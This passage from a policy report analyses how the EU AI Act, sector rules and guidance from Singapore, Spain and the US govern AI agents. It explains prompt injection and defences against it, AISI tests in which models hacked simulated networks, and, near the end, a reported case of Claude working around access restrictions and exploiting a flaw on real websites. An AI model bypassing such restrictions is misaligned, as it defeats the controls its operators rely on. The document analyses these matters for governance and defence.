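Critics of how the Act treats agents mostly accept that it covers them, and their dispute with the Commission is mainly about what happens after classification. Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argue in Tech Policy Press that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Their colleague Staes-Polet writes in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that whether agents qualify as high-risk is an open question.

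Gardhouse and Oueslati's criticism of the Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems is persuasive. The requirement assumes that an output is either right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation to measure it against. They also point out that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before using a high-risk system, does not extend to private employers. The supermarket chain could therefore let its agent rank 400 people without carrying out this assessment.

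The case against the Act is weaker on security. The objection is that the Act names familiar attacks, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, and omits prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. But Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a hidden instruction arguably is one. A standard or guideline could settle the point without changing the law.

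Nannini and colleagues report that others have similar doubts. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, which speaks for computing professionals, questioned in October 2025 whether existing oversight mechanisms are adequate for agents. Legal scholars have argued that the Act assumes a distinct product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved. The office agent fits none of these assumptions well. Its risk rose when a manager typed a request, and its customer may have become its provider at the same moment.

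Defenders of the Act reply that a technology-neutral definition stays useful for longer. Nannini and colleagues say that legislators chose a functional definition so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed, and Bristows makes the same point. Experience so far supports them, since Article 3(1) easily covers agents. A definition based on the agents of 2024, specifying a number of tool calls or a particular software design, might already be outdated.

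That reply defends Article 3(1), but it is a much weaker defence of Annex III, which is a list of uses and so goes out of date. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. When it does, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, so autonomy can influence which uses are added. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. It could add another use in employment, for example, but not office agents or coding agents as such. Adding a ninth area would require an amendment to the Act.

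Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance for the developers of the most capable models. They do not ask for a separate definition of agents, and both proposals are compatible with a neutral one. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests, and the outcome depends on the standards.

### Revised dates and unfinished standards

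The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until then, the supermarket chain's agent is subject to the AI Act's bans and transparency duties and to data protection law, but not to the high-risk rules.

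The Act applies the high-risk duties to systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The draft guidelines, which predate the final Omnibus, give the cut-off as 2 August 2026.

Late standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Those still in development covered risk management; logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness; cybersecurity; data quality; and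 bias.

The finished standard, on quality management, depends heavily on the unfinished ones. According to Nannini and colleagues, it requires a provider to identify which legal requirements apply and to choose a way of meeting each. Most of the methods are in the other standards. The maker of a recruitment agent can now organise its compliance work around a published European standard, but has no harmonised standard for testing whether the agent is biased.

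The Future Society predicted in an earlier report, cited by Nannini and colleagues, that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents. The drafts give some reason to be more hopeful. According to Nannini and colleagues, the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk and recommends, for example, that an email agent have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Security researchers published detailed catalogues of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle, and the working documents from January 2026 did not yet reflect them.

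## Agents in power, water and other critical infrastructure

Annex III, the AI Act's high-risk list, covers AI systems in critical infrastructure only if they are intended as safety components. Point 2 applies this condition to the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and to the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that helps run a power grid but is not intended as a safety component can therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

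### A cold evening on the grid

Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity network buys an AI agent to keep its lines within their limits. On Wednesday the agent forecasts that demand on one line, which can carry 10 megawatts, will reach 11 on Thursday evening. A neighbouring line could carry the surplus, but only through a transformer that a crew plans to shut down for maintenance on Thursday afternoon. The agent postpones the maintenance to the following week. At 17:40 on Thursday it closes one switch and opens another, shifting 2 megawatts to the neighbouring line.

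Postponing the maintenance was a sub-goal that nobody at the company had specified. If the transformer has a developing fault, the delay could destroy it. If the forecast for the neighbouring line is too low, that line overloads, a protective relay automatically cuts the current, and several thousand homes lose power. In the worst case, the agent sends current into a line that people are working on.

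### The safety-component test

The AI Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The European Union narrowed this definition in July 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that new wording ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety. Orrick describes this wording as an addition, so the test based on a component's failure apparently still applies.

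Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure's physical integrity, but that the infrastructure can function without. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's draft guidelines add that a system for electricity supply is high-risk only if its intended user is a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. Member states identify these companies under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. The same agent sold to a small municipal network might therefore not be high-risk. The regional operator is assumed here to be a critical entity.

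The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, places demand forecasting outside the high-risk class because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes from that class a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability, but finds no direct link between the system and potential harm.

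In the Commission's examples of gas pipelines and transport infrastructure, predictive maintenance is also outside the class because it is one precaution among several. Those tools only predict when equipment will need attention. The examples do not cover an agent changing the crew's schedule, but the same reasoning would probably exempt that step as long as the protective relays work independently.

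None of the examples involves an AI system that operates grid switches. In the closest one, which concerns road traffic, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but an analytics platform that cannot itself trigger changes is not. By analogy, an agent that operates switches to prevent an overload is probably high-risk. Because the draft guidelines assess linked actions together, the agent's forecasting and scheduling would then probably fall under the high-risk rules too.

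The water company's valve agent is easier to classify. The Commission lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as a safety component, so an agent that interprets the pressure and moves the valve should also qualify as one if its provider intends it for that purpose.

Recital 55 is hard to apply to agents that do more than protect infrastructure. The Commission compares a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges to an emergency button, because staff can manage the bridge without it. An agent that runs a network every day does not fit that description if the control room can no longer manage without it. Read literally, the recital would exclude such an agent from the class because it is indispensable. The second alternative in the definition should prevent this, since a recital cannot override an article, but a provider could still argue the point.

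### How advice and optimisation can escape

Suppose the vendor removes the agent's access to the switches. The agent now sends the control room a recommendation to close one switch and open another before 17:45. An operator carries it out, and the current flows as it did when the agent operated the switches itself.

A system that only advises operators is probably exempt. The European Commission exempts one that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because it gives operators more options and does not act itself. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. It does not discuss what happens when the system misses a problem and operators who are used to relying on it miss the problem too. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security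 Agency (CISA) and its partners, warns of this risk and adds that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

The exemption also fits poorly with the general part of the draft guidelines, under which human involvement does not affect classification. Two of the Commission's electricity examples are hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then merely enriches the operator's decision.

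A vendor might instead describe the agent as an optimiser that rearranges switches to reduce the energy power lines lose as heat. According to Orrick, under the July amendment, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, optimisation, efficiency or convenience are not safety components. It is uncertain whether this exclusion covers electricity networks, because it appears in a new Article 6(1a). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, that article applies from 2 August 2028, which is the date for AI in regulated products, not for Annex III uses. The word "solely" should also limit the exclusion, because an agent that moves load between lines to save energy can overload one of them.

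A third design combines an AI system that forecasts the load with a fixed-rule script that operates the switches whenever the forecast exceeds 10 megawatts. Forecasting alone is exempt, and the script is not an AI system. The draft rule on linked systems might cover the combination, but it was written for several AI systems working together.

Security agents raise a similar problem. The Commission's example of an exempt cybersecurity tool monitors network traffic, alerts staff and works independently of the grid's controls. The example does not settle whether an agent that can also disconnect a suspicious substation controller would be exempt. Such an agent has a security purpose, but a mistake could leave the control room unable to see or operate the substation.

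Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk class to systems that directly affect safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". The Florence School of Regulation notes the opposite complaint, that the test already leaves out important uses such as demand-side management, which shifts customers' consumption to other times. Eurelectric's concern about cost is reasonable, since a full conformity assessment for every forecasting tool would be excessive. But the distinction between direct and supportive systems matters little if operators follow nearly all of an agent's recommendations. The time operators have to check each recommendation would be a better guide to the risk, although a provider may not know this before it sells the product.

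### Security and incident reporting in the EU

If the agent is high-risk, Article 15 requires its provider to make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. For the grid agent, these include an attacker who plants false sensor readings or hides an instruction in a maintenance report. The article also calls for robustness to faults and errors, for example through backup systems. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for this article must require an agent's privileges to be controlled by the system's design, outside the language model. The switch controller would then refuse a forbidden command even if an attacker had caused the model to send it.

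Two other EU laws apply whether or not the agent is high-risk. The NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through national law, covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy and drinking water. These organisations must manage risks to their network and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior management must approve the measures. The maximum fine for essential entities must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty belongs to the grid company, so it covers the agent that operates switches, the agent that only advises and the split product.

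The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the manufacturers of connected hardware and software. Since September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely, provide security updates and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act will normally apply if the vendor sells software that the grid company installs. It may not cover an agent that runs purely as an online service, whose security would then depend more on NIS2.

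Suppose the agent misjudges the load on the neighbouring line and 4,000 homes lose power for six hours. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers have two days if the incident causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and normally 15 days in other cases, such as serious damage to property. If a grid company deploys the agent and discovers such an incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities. Some providers report directly to the Commission's AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

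A six-hour blackout is serious but may not be irreversible, so the AI Act might not require a report unless the blackout also injured someone or caused serious damage. NIS2 probably would, because it covers incidents that severely disrupt a service, whether or not an attack caused them. The grid company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

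A NIS2 report goes to the national cybersecurity authority or response team, which is mainly concerned with the company's service. A report under the AI Act goes to an authority that can order changes to the agent itself, which matters if a dozen other networks use it.

### Guidance and grid standards in the United States

CISA and agencies from six other countries published their principles for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, on 3 December 2025. The guidance explicitly covers AI agents, which it describes as software that can initiate autonomous actions. It places machine learning mostly close to the equipment, for example to detect faults, and language models mostly in business systems, where they use data exported from the control network.

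The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their other recommendations would affect the grid agent as follows:

- The control network would send data out to the agent without giving it permanent access back in.
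- Logs would record the agent under an identity of its own, distinct from any employee's.
- Conventional automation or staff would take over when the agent's performance fell below a set threshold.
- The vendor would disclose any sign that its AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

An agent that operates switches needs access to the control network, which conflicts with the first recommendation. The company could pass the agent's commands through a controlled gateway, and it would not have to justify this exception to anyone else, because the guidance is voluntary and expressly imposes no requirements.

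On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partners in five countries, including the US National Security Agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *Interagency AI agent guidance*, describes it as focusing on several agents working together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory, and able to decide what to do in its surroundings. Critical infrastructure and defence organisations are increasingly deploying such systems, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, but the guidance does not bind them.

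The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the binding rules for the American grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Because this test depends on the effect rather than on how the software works, a server running an agent that operates grid switches could easily meet it, while a tool that plans next week's maintenance might not. Depending on how much harm a system could do, the utility must control access to it, authorise changes to its software and report attacks.

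NERC's operating standards are written for a grid run by people. They require utilities to staff certain real-time positions with certified system operators, and they define a system operator as an individual. The standards also cover remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting a generator. The regional reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before a utility starts using it or substantially changes it. This review is difficult to apply to an agent that decides for itself which conditions matter and how to respond.

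The cold-evening example would probably fall outside these standards. They cover the bulk grid, broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. Federal law excludes local distribution, which usually includes 10-megawatt lines and is overseen by state regulators. Water companies have even fewer federal duties. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic controls, and to prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency dropped an attempt to add cybersecurity to routine inspections after several states challenged it in court.

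Among these instruments, only the two voluntary ones deal directly with agents that act on their own:

| Instrument | Binding | Trigger | Treatment of autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Yes, from December 2027 | Intended use as a safety component | Mentioned in the Act's definition of AI, absent from this test |
| NIS2 Directive | Yes, through national law | Sector and usually size of the organisation | No specific rule |
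| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Sale of connected hardware or software | No specific rule |
| NERC standards | Yes | Role in the bulk grid | Rules for automatic responses to predetermined conditions |
| CISA guidance, December 2025 | No | Use of AI in operational technology | Advises limits on unattended control |
| CISA guidance, May 2026 | No | Adoption of agents | Main subject |

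### A simulated company network

Infrastructure companies also face agents that other people direct against them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models could do for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

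AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the network's research section, but no route to it. Unlike earlier tests, this one contained no deliberately planted weaknesses. Zorz (2026) recounts in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

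The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The designers had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or human help could improve the results.

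The goal was control of office-type computers, so the test does not directly measure the danger to a power grid. An earlier AISI test, Cooling Tower, simulated an industrial control system. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Utilities normally separate their control systems from their office networks. An agent that reads staff emails and can also open switches connects the two, so an intruder who takes over the office network may not need to break into the control system separately. The Zero Energy result therefore matters more to a utility that has such an agent than to one that keeps its AI outside the control network. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

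### Whether sector rules already cover agents

There is a strong case that grid rules cover agents without mentioning them. Under the N-1 rule, transmission operators in Europe and North America must generally run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any single major component, such as a line or a large generator. The rule applies whether a person, a script or an agent chose the settings. Distribution companies have their own duties on safety and continuity of supply. All these rules apply equally to the agent that acts, the agent that advises and the split product, while the AI Act may treat the three differently. The protective relay in the example also works regardless of who closed the switch.

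These protections are weaker against decisions with slow effects. When the agent postpones the transformer's maintenance, it doesn't trip a relay or exceed a limit. If it does this every cold week, the transformer may fail in the spring, long after anyone would think to examine the agent's decisions. Cybersecurity rules may not help, because the agent used valid credentials for an action it was permitted to take. An ordinary maintenance policy could address this by requiring a named engineer to approve repeated delays, but someone first has to notice that the agent can cause them.

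Agents could also undermine the N-1 rule, whose basic version considers one failure at a time, though planners study some combined failures too. If 20 companies use the same model and it underestimates demand in an unusual cold spell, all 20 could make similar mistakes within an hour. Each may have followed its own rules without knowing that the others had bought the same agent. To test for this, grid regulators would need information on shared suppliers, which neither the AI Act's safety-component test nor a company-by-company security audit is designed to produce.

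Sector rules therefore look like the better starting point for physical safety, particularly for advisory systems that fall outside Annex III, but they would still need additions for agents. The simplest would be licence conditions taken from the CISA guidance, such as separate logs for agents and limits on unattended control. Regulators could apply these conditions to any software that influences switching, so that a vendor could not avoid them by calling its product an adviser or an optimiser.

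## Human oversight, permissions and stop controls

CISA's advice to limit unattended control is voluntary. The closest binding rule in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, it does not apply yet. When it does, it will not cover agents outside the high-risk class, such as one that refunds customers who were charged twice.

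### What Article 14 requires

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures. It can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Under the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

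- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

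Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires human approval of each result only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For all other uses, the provider judges how much oversight is enough.

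An inspector can check that judgement in two ways, neither of them satisfactory. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may prove little, with experiments on how well people oversee a system, which are expensive and hard to transfer from one workplace to another. For example, a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a tired employee presses it in time.

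### Why agents make each demand harder

Suppose the recruitment agent from the earlier example sends rejection emails as well as drafting them. The overseer of a simple ranking tool has one list to examine, but this agent produces its list through hundreds of small steps, such as opening files, running searches and writing notes to itself. If at step 12 it misreads a career break as a dismissal and writes that in its notes, the error affects every later step that relies on the note. The log may record everything, but the overseer has to read it to find the mistake, and each entry may look correct on its own.

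Article 14's provision on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. An agent that asks permission before acting is such a system, since each request is in effect a recommendation to say yes. After a hundred sensible requests, an overseer has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible too, and so reads it less carefully.

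Reversing an output helps little once the output has had its effect. A manager can reorder a ranking of job candidates but cannot recall 300 rejection emails. At one email a second, an agent can send them all in five minutes, and by the time an apology arrives the next morning, a candidate may have accepted another job.

Stopping is the least straightforward demand. Many agents have no obvious safe state comparable to a factory press with its jaws open and its power off. If the grid agent were halted after closing one switch but before opening another, it would leave the network in an arrangement that nobody planned. Halting the model also does not halt what it has already started, such as a scheduled payment, a script on another server or a second agent. A provider therefore has to decide in advance what the agent should finish, what it should undo and who takes over, even though it cannot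 fully predict the agent's steps.

### Approving everything, or only what cannot be undone

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, more than two people can do in eight-hour shifts even without breaks. If the agent works only during an eight-hour office day, it acts about every 14 seconds, so a single reviewer falls behind from the start unless the agent waits for each check.

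Now suppose 40 of the 2,000 actions are irreversible, such as payments, emails to outsiders and permanent deletions, and the agent needs approval only for those. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take 20 minutes. The company could allow five minutes for each and still finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

This choice relies on somebody having sorted the actions correctly. Whether an action can be undone often depends on timing. An employee can easily correct a wrong bank account number in a customer's record until the next payment goes out. The 1,960 actions that nobody reviews can also cause harm together. If an agent wrongly cuts the price of 1,960 products by 1%, each cut can be reversed, but the shop still loses money on every sale made at the wrong price.

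### How well people catch a machine's errors

Both arrangements depend on reviewers recognising a bad action when they see it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gathers several older experiments on this. In one, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), participants monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

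Medical studies have found similar effects among professionals. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked 302 clinicians to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Good AI advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 63.6% to 77.0%. When the researchers made the software favour a wrong answer, accuracy fell, even among experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

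Adding a person to an automated decision can also fail to improve it. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants the details of real criminal defendants and asked them to predict how each would behave if released before trial. Participants who also saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone.

These results may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did work that matched their real duties, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The mammography study is an exception, because the radiologists were doing a familiar task, though no patient's treatment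 depended on their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, concludes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, all of which an employer can change.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. None of the methods tested gave an overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both possible answers did help when the AI was wrong. But when participants researched a question online, they became more confident in the AI's answer even if it was false. The five minutes the company can now spend reviewing each irreversible action might therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate,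 unless they also get a reason to doubt the action, such as the best argument against it.

There is little evidence on how well people oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers who work with agents, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled, somewhat artificial checking tasks. The medical and courtroom experiments are of the second kind, since each asked people to judge one finished output at a time. People are unlikely to do better when supervising hundreds of linked actions, but nobody has measured how much worse they do.

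### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has produced the fullest governance framework written specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published it on 22 January 2026 and revised it on 20 May after more than 60 companies had commented. It addresses any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but the legal publisher Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

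The framework has four dimensions:

1. **Assess and bound the risks.** The organisation chooses tasks that suit an agent and limits its access to tools, data and outside systems.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers, and sets checkpoints where a person must approve.
3. **Use technical controls.** It tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
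4. **Enable users to act responsibly.** It tells them what the agent can do, trains them to supervise it and makes sure that they keep the skills to work without it.

The framework separates an agent's action-space (everything its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much freedom it has in deciding how to reach its goal). A debugging agent that can search every file however it chooses but cannot change any has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can deploy software, but only by following a fixed procedure with approval at each step, has little autonomy and a large action-space. An organisation can therefore make an agent safer by taking away a tool, without supervising it more closely. Article 14 helps providers less with this because it mentions autonomy and risk but not permissions.

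To assess a proposed use, the organisation considers how much damage an error could do and how likely one is. The damage depends on factors such as whether the agent handles sensitive data, can write as well as read, and can take actions that are hard to reverse. The likelihood depends on factors such as the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted content. IMDA suggests that a fixed workflow will sometimes suit the job better than an agent.

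IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing whether the approvals still work. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, had already identified automation bias as a growing problem with capable agents. The May revision added countermeasures, including monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) also highlights new case studies on systems with several agents and on agents from outside suppliers.

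Response times can show whether reviewers are reading what they approve, because someone who approves a ten-page contract in two seconds has not read it. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a rate near zero might mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a request that it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

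### Two of Singapore's case studies

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant agent that people use through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. Its developers released it with few security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified for sensitive data or financial transactions, and against creating one "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. It also recommends that the surrounding system enforce human approval where possible. A model may stop following a written instruction to ask before paying, but a payment service can reject any transfer that lacks a manager's approval code.

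The second case concerns Dayos, a Singapore automation company that replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
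| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production releases, security and permission changes | Nothing; people do the work |

This resembles the second half of the numerical illustration, but it also keeps the agent away from the riskiest work altogether. The tiers overlap, however, because an access request in the first tier usually ends with someone gaining a permission, and changing permissions belongs in the third. The agent also decides how urgent and complex each request is, so a request it misclassifies may never reach the engineer who would have caught the error. The person who requests a first-tier action is also the one who confirms it. Dayos regards these actions as reversible, but withdrawing someone's access does not recover the files they copied before the audit. IMDA reports a saving of $121,000 a year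 in licence fees but gives no error rate.

### Spain's "rule of 2"

The Spanish data protection authority's guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, February 2026) adapts a "rule of 2" that developers of the Chromium web browser formulated in 2021 and that others, including Meta, later applied to agents. Under the adapted rule, an agent should have human supervision if it processes information from uncontrolled sources, has access to sensitive information and can act automatically.

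The rule is mainly a defence against prompt injection. Suppose an agent answers a company's emails. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list. For the theft to work, the agent has to read the message, be able to open the list, and be able to send it out. Removing any one of these abilities defeats the attack, even if the model obeys the instruction. AEPD therefore accepts three combinations:

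| The agent has | The organisation must prevent |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled input and sensitive information | Automatic action without human supervision |
| Sensitive information and automatic action | Input without guarantees of integrity and security |
| Uncontrolled input and automatic action | Access to sensitive information or personal data |

"Action" includes both sending things outside the organisation and making changes inside it, such as rewriting the agent's own long-term memory. A company can apply the test on paper before buying anything, which makes it much easier to use than Article 14's requirement of effective oversight. Freshfields, a law firm, suggests businesses may treat AEPD's safeguards as a compliance checklist.

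AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, and the rule does little to prevent mistakes that involve no attack. The refund agent reads only the company's own records, so it can satisfy the rule and still pay the wrong nine people. Many useful agents also need all three abilities. One example is an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies. The rule then requires a person to supervise the replies, so the company again depends on a reviewer's attention.

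AEPD is more specific than Article 14 about what makes such a reviewer useful. It asks whether the person has training, the relevant information, enough time for each decision, independence from pressure and authority to change the result. An organisation that assigned one person to review all 2,000 daily actions in the illustration would fall short because that person would have too little time for each one. AEPD also warns against blaming the supervisor for failures caused by poor design.

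The guidance is not law, but it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies now, whether or not a system is on the AI Act's high-risk list. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction still applies if an employee simply approves the system's decisions without reviewing them.

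The AEPD recommends circuit breakers for problems that develop too quickly for a reviewer to catch. These interrupt an agent automatically when, for example, it repeats itself in a loop or starts retrieving data in bulk. They would suit the recruitment agent well, because a limit of 20 rejections an hour would give the manager time to notice a problem, with almost no disadvantage to the candidates.

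### American work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury describes planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors on obstacles to using agents.

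This work creates no duties comparable to those in Article 14, and it is at an earlier stage than the Singaporean and Spanish guidance. NIST's standards are also generally voluntary, though government agencies and large customers often require them in contracts. Starting with identity still makes sense because many agents work through an employee's account, and a database that cannot distinguish the agent from the employee cannot give the agent narrower permissions. The approval code in the payment example and the separate logs that CISA recommends also depend on being able to tell the two apart.

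### When agents get around restrictions

Permissions limit an agent only if it cannot get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, exploited a software flaw, and in other cases worked around access restrictions. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the cases much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

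*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. In Singapore's terms, it reduced the action-space rather than relying on closer supervision alone. That is a sound choice when the restrictions inside a tool have proved unreliable, especially because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company whose agent books travel or files forms for customers cannot disconnect it from the web in the same way, but it can limit the agent to approved sites and require a person's approval before any form is sent. Websites can also refuse sensitive submissions from anyone whose identity they have not verified.

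## Systems that change themselves after approval

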